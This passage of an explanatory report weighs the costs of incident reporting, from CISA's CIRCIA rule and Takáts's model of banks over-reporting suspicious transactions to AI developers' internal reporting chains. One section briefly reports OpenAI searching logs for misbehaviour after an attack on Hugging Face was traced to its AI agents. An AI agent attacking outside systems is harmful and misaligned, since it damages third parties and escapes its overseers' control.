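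Regulators spend more per report than companies do. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year for roughly 26,000 reports, or about $4,400 each, while a company would spend about $375 filling one in. This comparison overstates the gap, since CISA's budget also covers threat analysis, warnings and computer systems, and much of it would stay the same with fewer reports. Still, a legislature that requires reports without funding staff to read them will get little benefit from them. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) cites figures from a November hearing that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, although it expects to hire more than 400 in the coming months.

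CIRCIA's reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The final rule's text isn't public, so its costs could differ from the 2024 estimates.

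Banks have a heavier duty, because they must monitor their customers' transactions as well as report suspicious ones. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) cite work by the accounting firm KPMG in which banks named transaction monitoring as the least cost-effective part of their anti-money laundering effort. They add that even senior managers did not properly assess what the spending might achieve.

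### How too many reports can hide the important ones

Each extra report also makes the others less informative, an effect that timesheets don't record. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this problem for banks in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). Takáts assumes that a bank sees an imperfect sign of whether a transaction is money laundering, and that its short report can't convey everything it knows. In the model, the government fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

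Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, for laundering and honest transactions alike. Of the 108 transactions that look suspicious, nine are laundering and 99 are honest. Of the 892 that look normal, one is laundering. If the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, one report in 12 involves laundering, which helps investigators a great deal. If it reports all 1,000, one in 100 does, the same rate as picking transactions at random.

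The size of the fine determines which of these happens. A bank will report a normal-looking transaction if:

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government proves it without a report × fine > cost of reporting

If the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering and a report costs $50, the bank starts reporting every transaction once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million (50 × 892 × 100). If monitoring costs $1 per transaction, a fine below about $71,000 gives the bank no reason to monitor at all. Monitoring all 1,000 transactions and reporting the suspicious ones would cost $6,400, and the bank would avoid only a 1% chance of a fine on each of nine transactions.

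In the model, as the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then fall back to their original level. Society ends up worse off than with no fines, because banks pay for monitoring and for reports from which investigators learn nothing. The best fine also falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder and the bank already faces a greater risk of being caught. A legislature that responded to an alarming AI incident with both tougher investigations and higher fines could set fines too high for the same reason.

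Takáts cites evidence from the United States, where fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, then by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. The US Treasury's financial crime unit complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

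This fits the model but doesn't prove it. The figures cover one country for less than a decade, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Prosecutions are also only one use of the reports.

Gara and colleagues tested the idea more carefully in Italy by comparing banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar uninspected banks. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports, mainly when the inspection led to some action, such as a reprimand or a sanction. Italy's financial intelligence unit rated the additional reports about as highly as the earlier ones, so there was no sign of dilution. Banks also labelled more of their reports high-risk after an inspection, but the unit's ratings did not shift in the same way. Either the banks sincerely saw more danger or they wanted to look diligent.

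The Italian result is good evidence that pressure on banks doesn't always produce useless reports. It doesn't rule out Takáts's model, which also predicts better reporting when fines rise from a low level. Supervisors did not choose banks at random, and the study could not separate the effects of mild letters from those of heavy fines. An earlier comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden, which Gara and colleagues summarise, gives more support to Takáts's model. The Netherlands and the United States both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports then became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors preferred to educate banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where sanctions were harsher.

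Better sorting might also solve the problem without lower fines. *Know your red flags* (2025) automatically scores the risk of leaked bank reports, using the sums involved and the financial secrecy of the countries the money passed through. It argues that a common format and such a score could turn a neglected mass of reports into a ranked list. CIRCIA has prompted the same dispute. Commenters feared that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), while CISA said that technology and better procedures could handle the volume.

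The model applies less strongly inside an AI developer, where an engineer can attach the log and the central body can ask her questions, so a report conveys much more than a yes or no. Even with the low threshold in the earlier example, a reported event was about nine times as likely to be legally reportable as one picked at random. The danger is greater between the company and a state regulator, which may receive only a date and a brief summary.

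Takáts would lower fines and charge banks a fee for each report. A fee would be a mistake for incident reports from staff, because it would discourage reports of the near misses that a company most needs to hear about. A better safeguard against over-reporting is to punish only people who knowingly stay silent. Engineers who know they won't be punished for honestly judging an event harmless have no reason to report everything they see.

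### The cost of finding out late

Searching for incidents afterwards can be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour, using around 7,000 dedicated AI chips (GPUs). At that rate, ten days of searching would cost more than a year of the invented reporting chain, and ninety days would cost more than $45 million.

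The figure works out to about $3 per GPU-hour, close to a commercial rental price, so it probably leaves out most of the cost of the staff who check the results. It also leaves out the costs to the 100-plus organisations OpenAI has notified, many of which presumably had to search their own systems.

However, a better reporting chain would not have saved all this money. Perhaps nobody had noticed the Medicare breach before the review, in which case staff could not have reported it. A careful company would also search its old logs after discovering a new kind of failure, even if its staff had reported well. OpenAI disclosed the figure while apologising to Australia, when it had an incentive to show how seriously it was taking the problem.

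The comparison does show that the chain would cost little compared with what a developer willingly spends after something goes wrong. It would pay for itself if it shortened such a search by ten days each year, which seems achievable. If a central body had heard about the late-May sighting, it could have started a narrower search almost two months before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. But no published figures show how much smaller that search would have been.

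### Ways to cut the cost

The largest saving would come from having the central body review routine reports in groups. Suppose that 60% of the 12,000 reports it receives are about a few familiar kinds of event that have always proved harmless. If it reviewed these weekly, at 15 minutes per report instead of the average 70, it could save up to 6,600 hours and reduce the budget from 13 posts to just under ten. Staff would still report each event immediately, and software would check each report for signs of urgency. The central body should also fully investigate a random sample from each group, since a familiar kind of event may stop being harmless.

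Lawyers' time is also easy to cut. If they spent an hour on each of the 10% of reports that need investigation, and none on the rest, the total would fall from 4,000 hours to 1,200.

A short first notice saves time during the incident, when companies have the least to spare. CISA plans to accept "unknown at this time" as an answer to some questions in a first report. This mostly postpones the work, since the company must supply the missing facts later and CISA expects an update to take more than twice as long as the first report. But CISA also assumes that only half of incidents will need an update, so companies would avoid chasing some details that turn out not to matter. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for periodic, aggregated reports would save more work on minor events.

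Better forms help a little. CISA's planned form would show each company only the questions that apply to it, and could carry answers from the first report into an update. In November, CISA added standard terms for attackers' methods to its existing voluntary form. MeriTalk says this will make related incidents easier to link. An AI developer could similarly base its internal form on its reporting list, so that teams who see the same behaviour describe it in the same words.

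A single form that several regulators would accept is the most popular request and the hardest to deliver. CIRCIA would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency that has an agreement to share reports with CISA. CISA couldn't estimate the savings because it had not yet made those agreements. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

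Using one report to satisfy two regulators can also weaken a company's legal protection against the second. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, other government bodies could not take enforcement action using information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* describes an exception for bodies that let the company meet their reporting requirements through that report.

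AI developers needn't wait for governments to agree. The central body can keep one master record with every field that California, New York, Illinois and the EU require, and generate each notice from it. If four filings then took as much work as one, the company would save about 630 of the 840 hours in the earlier calculation. That is only a third of a full-time post, but the saving would come when the company may have just 24 hours to send the first notice. The four authorities would also be less likely to receive conflicting accounts.
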